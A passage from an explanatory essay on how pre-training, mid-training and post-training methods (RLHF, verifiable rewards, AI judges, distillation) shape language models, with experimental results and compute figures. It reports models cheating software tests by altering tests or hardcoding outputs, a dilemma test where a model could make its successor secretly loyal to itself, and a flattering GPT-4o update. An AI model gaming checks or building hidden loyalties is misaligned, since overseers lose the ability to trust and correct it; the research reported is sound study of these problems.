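The proofs assume that only the network's last layer learns, that each prompt has exactly one correct reply, and that the reward is 1 for that reply and 0 for any other. But an everyday request, such as a question about houseplants, can have many good answers, and a labeller can prefer a half-good reply to a bad one. The proofs therefore don't establish that RLHF will face the same barrier, though something like it appears in practice. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the post-trained version of Qwen3-8B was generally more likely than its base model to solve a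 problem, but both had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest ones.

### Starting reinforcement learning early

Both theories require a decent starting model, but neither requires a finished one. To find out how early reinforcement learning can begin, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pre-trained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy further on mathematics problems in several ways:

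- reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for the right final answer and a small one for the right format
- SFT on one worked solution per problem
- SFT on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem
- SFT followed by reinforcement learning, which is the usual order

Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early. On GSM8K's school maths problems, it raised the single-attempt accuracy of the model saved after 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, it did better than SFT on single attempts and about as well as the usual order of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, although the model had never seen a worked solution.

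Before 10 billion tokens, success also depended on the random seed, and otherwise identical runs could work or fail. In one failed run, the reward on held-out problems stalled at 10%, all of it for formatting, because the model hadn't learned to solve the problems. The 18% comes from a run that worked.

The best predictor of success was how often the starting copy could solve a problem within several attempts, as the coverage argument would suggest. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than the usual order. A model with 4 billion weights started from a higher score but gained no more from the training than the small model. Adding 10 billion tokens, most of them mathematics, to the small model's pre-training made its gain much larger. Giving the model 64 attempts at each problem during training instead of 5 made little difference to its final performance.

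On six tests unrelated to mathematics, reinforcement learning left scores essentially unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 percentage points. This result may not hold for rewards based on human preferences. InstructGPT's reading scores fell much further during reinforcement learning than during SFT, until OpenAI mixed web text back into the training.

Bansal and colleagues also question whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can do. When they applied it directly to a base model, success rose both on the first attempt and within 32 attempts. It lowered the 32-attempt score only when it followed SFT, and then only slightly. They conclude that SFT causes the narrowing. But Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake trained ones at tens or hundreds of attempts, so 32 may be too few to rule out the same reversal. When Bansal and colleagues averaged the updates from SFT and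 reinforcement learning at every step, the model did better within 32 attempts than with any other method that used one solution per problem, but somewhat worse on the first attempt.

The experiment covered only mathematics, where a program can check an answer even if the prose is clumsy, and no human labellers were involved. A model trained on 4 billion tokens may be able to find the answer to a sum by chance long before it can write two pieces of advice worth comparing. The experiment therefore shows that a second training phase can start very early in the first, but it doesn't show that this is possible with RLHF.

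If developers taught good behaviour early and then returned to training on web text, that training would push the model back towards imitating the web, just as it would train a model out of answering the question about France. They could avoid this by changing the text.

### Marking text as good or bad

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of building preferences into pre-training. The most reliable was conditional training, in which a program scores every sentence in the training text and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns to predict the text along with the markers. When someone uses the model, the program supplies the "good" marker first.

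Training still uses the ordinary loss, and the marker signals what kind of text follows, much as fourteen example conversations do in a prompt. The model can therefore learn facts from an offensive sentence without tending to write offensively.

The models had only 124 million weights, and automatic scores for toxicity, personal information and Python style stood in for human preferences. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity of the models' text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Deleting bad documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced the models' abilities more than any other method.

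The team then tested whether the same feedback would work as well if it came later. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 when feedback ran throughout training, 0.0018 when it began halfway and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. After ten rounds of hostile prompting, the early-feedback model leaked as much as a late-feedback model did after one, though its score was still rising when the test ended.

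The late feedback in this experiment was supervised. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but left it out because they couldn't get competitive results with it. So the experiment is good evidence that a given kind of feedback does more when there is more of it, but it only weakly supports the claim that early feedback works better than RLHF.

### Rewriting the web

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the training text more thoroughly, for models with 1.7 billion weights. Classifiers rated web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote unsafe pages as lessons, podcasts and conversations, and turned the worst ones into dialogues where someone politely refuses a harmful request. A page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a talk in which a parent explains to a child why people did this and why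 it was wrong.

Before post-training, the ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the model pre-trained on the new text. Both models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, and both figures fell to nearly zero. Someone who tested only the finished assistants would have seen almost no effect from the change in pre-training.

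Then the team fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, which is unrelated to safety. The ordinary model's rate of complying with harmful requests rose to 38.8%, most of the way back to its original level. The table shows how this rate changed as the team added to the pre-training text.

| Pre-training text | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
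| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | 8.4% |

The warning tags mark unsafe passages during pre-training, and a search method then steers the model away from continuations that seem likely to lead to a tag. Teaching the tags only during fine-tuning left the figure at about 30%.

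The model in the second row, which had read only harmless text, was more likely to help with harmful requests, presumably because it had never learned what made them harmful.

Starting with such text from the first token may not be best either. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) kept the data the same and introduced the safety measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of pre-training. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% often gave the most robust models, and the benefit was clearest after fine-tuning on harmless data. Starting at 0% worked better for methods that steer the model while it writes.

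### Stories about machines

If an assistant is a character that a model first learns about in pretraining, what people write about AI should affect how the assistant behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion weights. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most documents about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth. All four then went through identical SFT and DPO.

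The test gave the models a situation and two possible actions. In one situation, the model had to design its successor and could make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The first column of results comes from base models that had been told they were an AI, and the last two come from the finished models, with different instructions.

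| Text about AI in pre-training | Before post-training | After: "You are an AI assistant" | After: "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 12% | 9% |

The good examples had a large effect that mostly lasted. The gap between the first and last rows was 36 percentage points before post-training, 29 after it, and 25 with the more demanding instruction. On questions that the team had written no documents for, the good examples reduced the base model's rate from 40% to 6%, so the model had not just memorised the answers.

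A simple account of persistence doesn't easily explain the third row, where the model that read about bad AI started out worst but ended up better than the one that read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has learned to represent clearly. But when they added such documents only near the end of pre-training, the models chose the bad option 67% to 74% of the time before post-training and 47% to 48% of the time afterwards, which is worse than the ordinary model. The researchers can't fully explain the difference.

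The table is limited evidence about RLHF for several reasons. The post-training included no reinforcement learning. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing toxic or dangerous requests, whereas the test was about deception and seeking power, so the second phase did little to target what the test measured. And the released versions of OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, which were not part of the experiment, scored 13% and 14% with the simpler instruction, so other recipes can evidently reach about the same level as the model with good examples.

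The effect was also rather narrow. Fiction about admirable machines, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than documents about the kinds of dilemma in the test. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one bad habit produces others. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on a personality test.

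### Does the second phase overwrite the first?

The personality and dilemma results point in opposite directions. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) adds a case of later training overriding earlier training. A model was given 190 million tokens meant to instil certain motivations during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. Fine-tuning on 45,000 tokens that pointed to competing motivations overrode them, though the earlier text was more than 4,000 times as long.

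This experiment and *Safety Pretraining* ended with different kinds of training, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In *Safety Pretraining*, a round of school mathematics was enough to bring back habits from the web, though the mathematics had no bearing on harmful requests. Here, the 45,000 tokens directly opposed what the model had learned. A reasonable reading is that later training easily overrides a tendency from pre-training when it targets that tendency, but not when it targets something else. Behaviour that the model learned only in a short second phase is easier to undo by accident. The results on the dilemmas also fit this reading, since the post-training did not target them.

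On this reading, early training is useful as a default for situations that the second phase doesn't cover, but recent evidence is mixed even on that. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found that the extra text helped when post-training fully specified the desired behaviour. Contrary to expectation, the text did not make up for gaps in the post-training data, and it lost its effect when it only described a behaviour and no direct example appeared at any stage. The paper also cites work by Kutasov and colleagues from earlier in 2026, in which some effects of such text lasted through both SFT and reinforcement learning.

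### What early teaching costs

In *Safety Pretraining*, a model produced more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text, nearly 200,000 times as much as the example replies that labellers wrote for InstructGPT. This meant spending on computing rather than wages, but people can check only a tiny fraction of the text. Marking text takes less computing than rewriting it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the scoring model can be much smaller than the model in training, and that Google got good results on toxicity in PaLM 2 by marking only a fraction of the text.

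Teaching good behaviour earlier may also make a model less capable. Adding examples of good AI behaviour lowered the average score on seven standard tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, though Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

Values learned in pre-training are also hard to revise. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o quickly because it still had an earlier version of the same model. If the flattery had come from trillions of tokens of pre-training text, OpenAI would have had no earlier version without it. Tice and colleagues found a partial solution. They took a base model that had finished training on ordinary text and trained it on a billion more tokens, half of them from examples of good behaviour. After post-training it chose the bad option 14% of the time, almost as good as the 12% for the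 model that had read such examples throughout. A developer who wanted to change the model's values would still have to repeat the second phase, but not the whole of the first.

The hardest choice is what a model should learn. LIMA failed to detect the bad intention behind the question about a neighbour's dog, and a model trained without any text about people poisoning pets would be even less likely to detect it. Rewriting text preserves more information than deleting it, but some is still lost. For example, neither the town nor the year appears in the part of the Duluth conversation that Maini and colleagues print. Markers and tags keep the original text, including anything harmful that a determined user might extract from the model. Developers may prefer that a model not learn about some subjects at all, and Tice and colleagues cite evidence that strict filtering can keep it from learning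 a chosen technical topic. They suggest combining the methods by adding good examples, rewriting most of the bad ones, and deleting only what is especially dangerous.

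## How large is the second phase, and how much of it is still human feedback?

When OpenAI made InstructGPT, the second phase took much less compute than the first. Ouyang and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for the largest model at 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ calculations a second.) By late 2026 some developers were using more machine time for the second phase than for the first. The later rows of the table come from Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) and are in GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran.

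| Model | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 60 petaflop/s-days | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million GPU-hours | 0.14 million GPU-hours | about 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million GPU-hours | about 7.1 million GPU-hours | more than 170% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million GPU-hours | about 0.44 million GPU-hours | about 400% |

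Lambert takes the DeepSeek figures from the company's own papers. The start-up Reflection AI reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it used 6,144 Nvidia chips for under four weeks to pre-train Beam, then about 10,500 of the same chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning. The last row, for Inkling, is less certain because Thinking Machines Lab published how long pre-training took but not how many chips it used. Lambert assumed about 1,500. If the real number was 3,000, the ratio would be about 2 instead of 4.

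The change was quick. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pre-training. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has since estimated how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. In the chart that Lambert reproduces, pre-training's share falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training's rises from 5% to 55%. The later figures are estimates, and they cover whole companies, which can post-train the same base model many times, so they don't give the ratio for any single model.

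### Why GPU-hours mislead

Lambert warns that reinforcement learning takes a smaller share of the calculations than of the GPU-hours, because it spends much of its time sampling replies from the model. In pre-training, a chip can work on thousands of tokens at once, since the whole text already exists. When a model writes, it must finish each token before starting the next, and the chips must fetch the weights from memory every time. Writing many replies at once reduces the chips' idle time but doesn't eliminate it. Even in pre-training, Beam's chips did only 21% of the calculations they theoretically could.

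Training on a token takes about six calculations for each weight in use, and writing one takes about two, so a token that a model writes and then learns from takes about eight. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in pre-training and made a little over 100 million attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning. If an attempt averaged 50,000 tokens (an invented figure), the second phase would have needed about 28% as many calculations as the first, despite taking 1.7 times as many GPU-hours. The two phases would need the same number of calculations at about 180,000 tokens per attempt. This rough estimate leaves out the extra calculations for handling very long texts and running the models that grade the attempts, both of which would raise the second phase's share.

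In some models, the second phase now takes more machine time than the first, though it may not involve more computation. It is far larger than it was for InstructGPT, whose reinforcement learning consisted of 256,000 single replies, about one for every 400 of Beam's attempts.

### Tasks with a check

Humans judged almost none of those attempts. Reflection's main run covered mathematics, science, programming, command-line work, web search, the use of other software tools and professional office work. Nearly all of it relied on tasks where a program or another model could check the result. The company collected several million such tasks and kept nearly a million.

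The training method is a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). InstructGPT's training used an extra network to predict the reward for each prompt. In GRPO, the model instead tries the same task several times, and the group's average reward replaces that prediction. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. (Many versions also divide these differences by their spread.) If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is one reason Reflection removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model it was training.

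Verifiable rewards are harder to implement than they sound. For mathematics, the model puts its final answer in a marked box and a program compares it with the stored one. Reflection found that an existing checker rejected correct answers because of how they were typed, and accepted some wrong ones. In science, when the stored answer to a question was 3.5 m/s, judge models were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s, or the same speed in centimetres per second. The team rewrote such questions to specify units and precision. It also dropped yes-or-no questions, since a model rewarded for lucky guesses may learn to guess.

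Software tasks come with tests that must fail before the repair and pass after it. But a model can pass by altering the tests or by writing the expected output into the program. Reflection therefore ran the tests in a separate environment and had another model examine each solution that passed. If this judge found cheating, the attempt earned no more than a failed one of the same length. The team kept updating the judge's rubric as the model found new ways to cheat. For command-line tasks, it also had an agent look for ways to get full marks without doing the work, then discarded every task where the agent succeeded.

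Much of the cost comes from the length of the tasks. Half of Beam's attempts took more than about 12 minutes, and in about a fifth of training steps, at least one attempt had taken over six hours. Lambert shows similar figures from Microsoft for a million attempts in one day of training. The median attempt took 2 minutes for following instructions, 7 for mathematics and science, 51 for web research and 93 for software engineering, where the model typically took 249 turns. Each attempt at such a task also needs its own isolated computing environment. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection ran about 1.3 billion of these environments, counting tests and experiments.

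Reflection also penalized the model for every token it used. The company's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model trained with a carelessly set penalty "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up uses the fewest tokens.

### Judgements by other models

Many requests have no answer that a program can check, and people are too slow and expensive to grade 100 million attempts. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had an answer to this in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced part of the labellers' work with a language model's. It had two stages:

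1. An assistant replied to requests meant to provoke harmful answers. It then criticised its own reply in the light of a written principle and rewrote it, and the developers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten replies.
2. The new model wrote two replies to each request. Another language model read both replies and one of the principles, and judged which reply fitted it better. A reward model learned from these choices, and reinforcement learning went on as in ordinary RLHF.

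The second stage, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses the same mathematics but replaces a person's choices with a model's. Bai and colleagues used it only for harmlessness, with about 183,000 comparisons by the model, and kept about 135,000 comparisons by people for helpfulness. People still decided what counted as harmless, but they did so by writing sixteen principles instead of making thousands of individual choices.

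Anthropic still works this way. When it published a much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies. Other developers use model judges for much more than questions of harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions them at nearly every step, from choosing web pages to grading science answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that many coding tasks had a grader that checked the model's approach as well as whether its program passed the tests. Such a grader does a job close to what a human labeller once did, and it has the same weakness. If an approach can score higher by looking tidy, models will be rewarded for looking tidy, and a policy trained against the grader 100 million times has many more chances to find such flaws than InstructGPT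 had.

### Where people's preferences remain

Models now also write many of the example replies that labellers used to write. Reflection fine-tuned Beam's main version on the correct, good-quality solutions that an earlier version of the model had written. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* describes fine-tuning on synthetic examples of code, mathematics, science and general knowledge before reinforcement learning.

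People still contribute, but mostly at other points in the process. They write the principles and rubrics that the judges apply, and they check the judges. Reflection had human experts review its automatic quality checks for command-line tasks, to find cases where a judge model had applied a check in a way that did not fit its purpose. The tasks also contain a great deal of human judgement. When Reflection turned a past repair to open-source software into a task, somebody had already decided that the software was faulty and what a proper repair looked like.

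Direct comparisons by people are still in use, or were recently. In 2025 Anthropic had enough human preference labels for Wen and colleagues to use them as the standard when testing a reward model trained without human labels. Product users also provide feedback. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o that year drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Thinking Machines Lab tested early versions of Inkling under another name on OpenCode, a programming tool, to see how they did on real work. Such trials inform developers' decisions even if users' opinions are never used as rewards.

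Preferences probably matter most in training an assistant's character, since no program can check whether a reply is tactful or a joke is worth making. Character training is also poorly documented. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, lists it and its effects on safety and trust among six research questions he considers vastly underexplored.

The human share of the second phase is therefore hard to express as a percentage. People must give only a tiny fraction of the rewards directly in a run like Beam's, but their influence may still be large, since one sentence in a rubric can decide millions of rewards. However, a rubric contains only what its writers thought of in advance, whereas a labeller comparing two replies can object to something nobody had put into words.

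### One model from start to finish

Most leading developers publish little about their training data. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released the data for its Olmo 3 models, along with copies of the models saved during training, so anyone can inspect the whole training sequence. The table follows the 7-billion-weight model that reasons before answering.

| Stage | Amount | What the model learned from |
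|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.9 trillion tokens | Web pages, scientific papers, code |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens | Selected mathematics, code, questions with answers, instructions, worked reasoning |
| Training on long texts | 50 billion tokens | Long documents, many of them scientific papers, mixed with mid-training text |
| SFT | about 45 billion tokens | Reasoning and answers by other models |
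| DPO | about 150,000 pairs of replies | Better and worse replies by other models |
| Reinforcement learning | about 100,000 prompts | The model's own attempts at mathematics, code, instructions and chat |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone used about 80,000 times as many tokens as labellers wrote for InstructGPT. That is more than any person could write, and people did not attempt to write that much at this stage.

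The DPO stage most closely resembles classic RLHF because it learns from pairs of replies, but no person compared the replies in these pairs. For the reasoning model, the developers took the preferred reply from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model's reply would usually be better. The pairs therefore reflected a difference in ability between two models, although DPO was designed to learn human preferences. In the final stage, programs checked the mathematics, code and instruction-following, and a language model graded the chat.

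By 2026, according to Lambert, the typical recipe was to train several specialist models from a common starting point and then merge them into one. He traces the practice to MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and names DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that followed.

The merging uses on-policy distillation. The final model, or student, writes a reply, and the specialist for that kind of request acts as teacher by calculating how probable it would have found each token. The signal for a token is:

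log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

If the student gave a token 60% and the teacher would have given it 6%, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. The method trains the student on its own writing, as in reinforcement learning, and scores each token separately, as in pre-training. Averaged over the student's replies, the signal is minus the divergence KL(student‖teacher). The model being trained is the first argument of this divergence, as it is in RLHF.

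Reflection made Beam from two specialists, one for difficult tasks and one for alignment, which includes refusing harmful requests. Reflection therefore trained ability and conduct separately within the second phase, but the two weren't independent. When Reflection gave the same safety training to a model with 501 billion weights instead of 100 billion, wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell by 48.7%. Presumably the larger model understood requests better, so it was better at telling harmless ones from dangerous ones.

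### What counts as "before"?

The Olmo 3 table doesn't show a clear line between the phases. Mid-training and the training on long texts both use the pre-training loss, and the institute released its base model after both. But the mid-training text includes instructions and worked reasoning, which used to belong to the second phase. In his current outline of training, Lambert combines mid-training and SFT into one stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning because they overlap so much.

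Beam's mid-training deliberately included examples of answering questions and completing tasks. For one part, a model rewrote questions from technical forums, removed personal details and wrote new answers without seeing the accepted ones. Filters then removed wrong answers. Another part consisted of complete command-line tasks with instructions, a working environment, a hidden test and a reference solution. A model trained on such text will have learned a good deal about answering questions before its training as an assistant begins.

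Judgements about what makes a good text also affect the first phase, by shaping what the model reads. For Beam's pre-training, judge models scored samples of web pages from 0 to 4, and the team used the scores to choose its filters. This is very different from RLHF, although the judgements came partly from developers and partly from a model.

Other assistant text enters the training data unintentionally, through chatbot replies that people have posted online. Lambert finds it unclear whether a "true base model", with little ability to reason step by step in writing, still exists, even inside the laboratories.

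This complicates any experiment that compares a model before and after the second phase. Suppose that a model trained on raw web text answers the question about the capital of France 30% of the time, that mid-training raises this to 70%, and that post-training raises it to 95% (invented figures again). Someone comparing the released base model, which has already been mid-trained, with the assistant will conclude that post-training added 25 percentage points. They might also attribute the full 70% to predicting ordinary text, although 40 of those points came from text that developers had chosen to make the model answer.

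An error of this kind makes the second phase look more like a finishing touch than it is, and it affects some of the evidence more than the rest. Meta's training text for Llama 2 ended in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, so transcripts of ChatGPT can't explain why Lin and colleagues got good answers from the base model with three examples. That explanation can't be ruled out for the newer base models that Qin and colleagues used to repair software. Before post-training, their own model improved sharply after its developers added records similar to an agent's work. The solutions that Yue and colleagues found in base models after hundreds of attempts may also come partly from worked solutions in the training text.

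The error can also go the other way, because a big gain from reinforcement learning may depend on mid-training, which the comparison leaves out. Reinforcement learning works better after mid-training, and Lambert calls the reasoning in mid-training text crucial to running it at a large scale. Leaving out mid-training can also hide losses. Karouzos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the base model's variety, but that base model had already been through mid-training, which may have reduced its variety.

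Researchers can avoid much of this by pre-training models themselves, as Shen and colleagues did with chess and Tice and colleagues did with stories about AI. They then know exactly what is in the training data, but they can rarely afford to train a model as large as the ones people use. Alternatively, they can measure a public model at several points in training instead of two. With Olmo 3, they could measure one copy from before mid-training, one from after it, and one from each later stage, to separate the effect of the selected text from that of ordinary web text.
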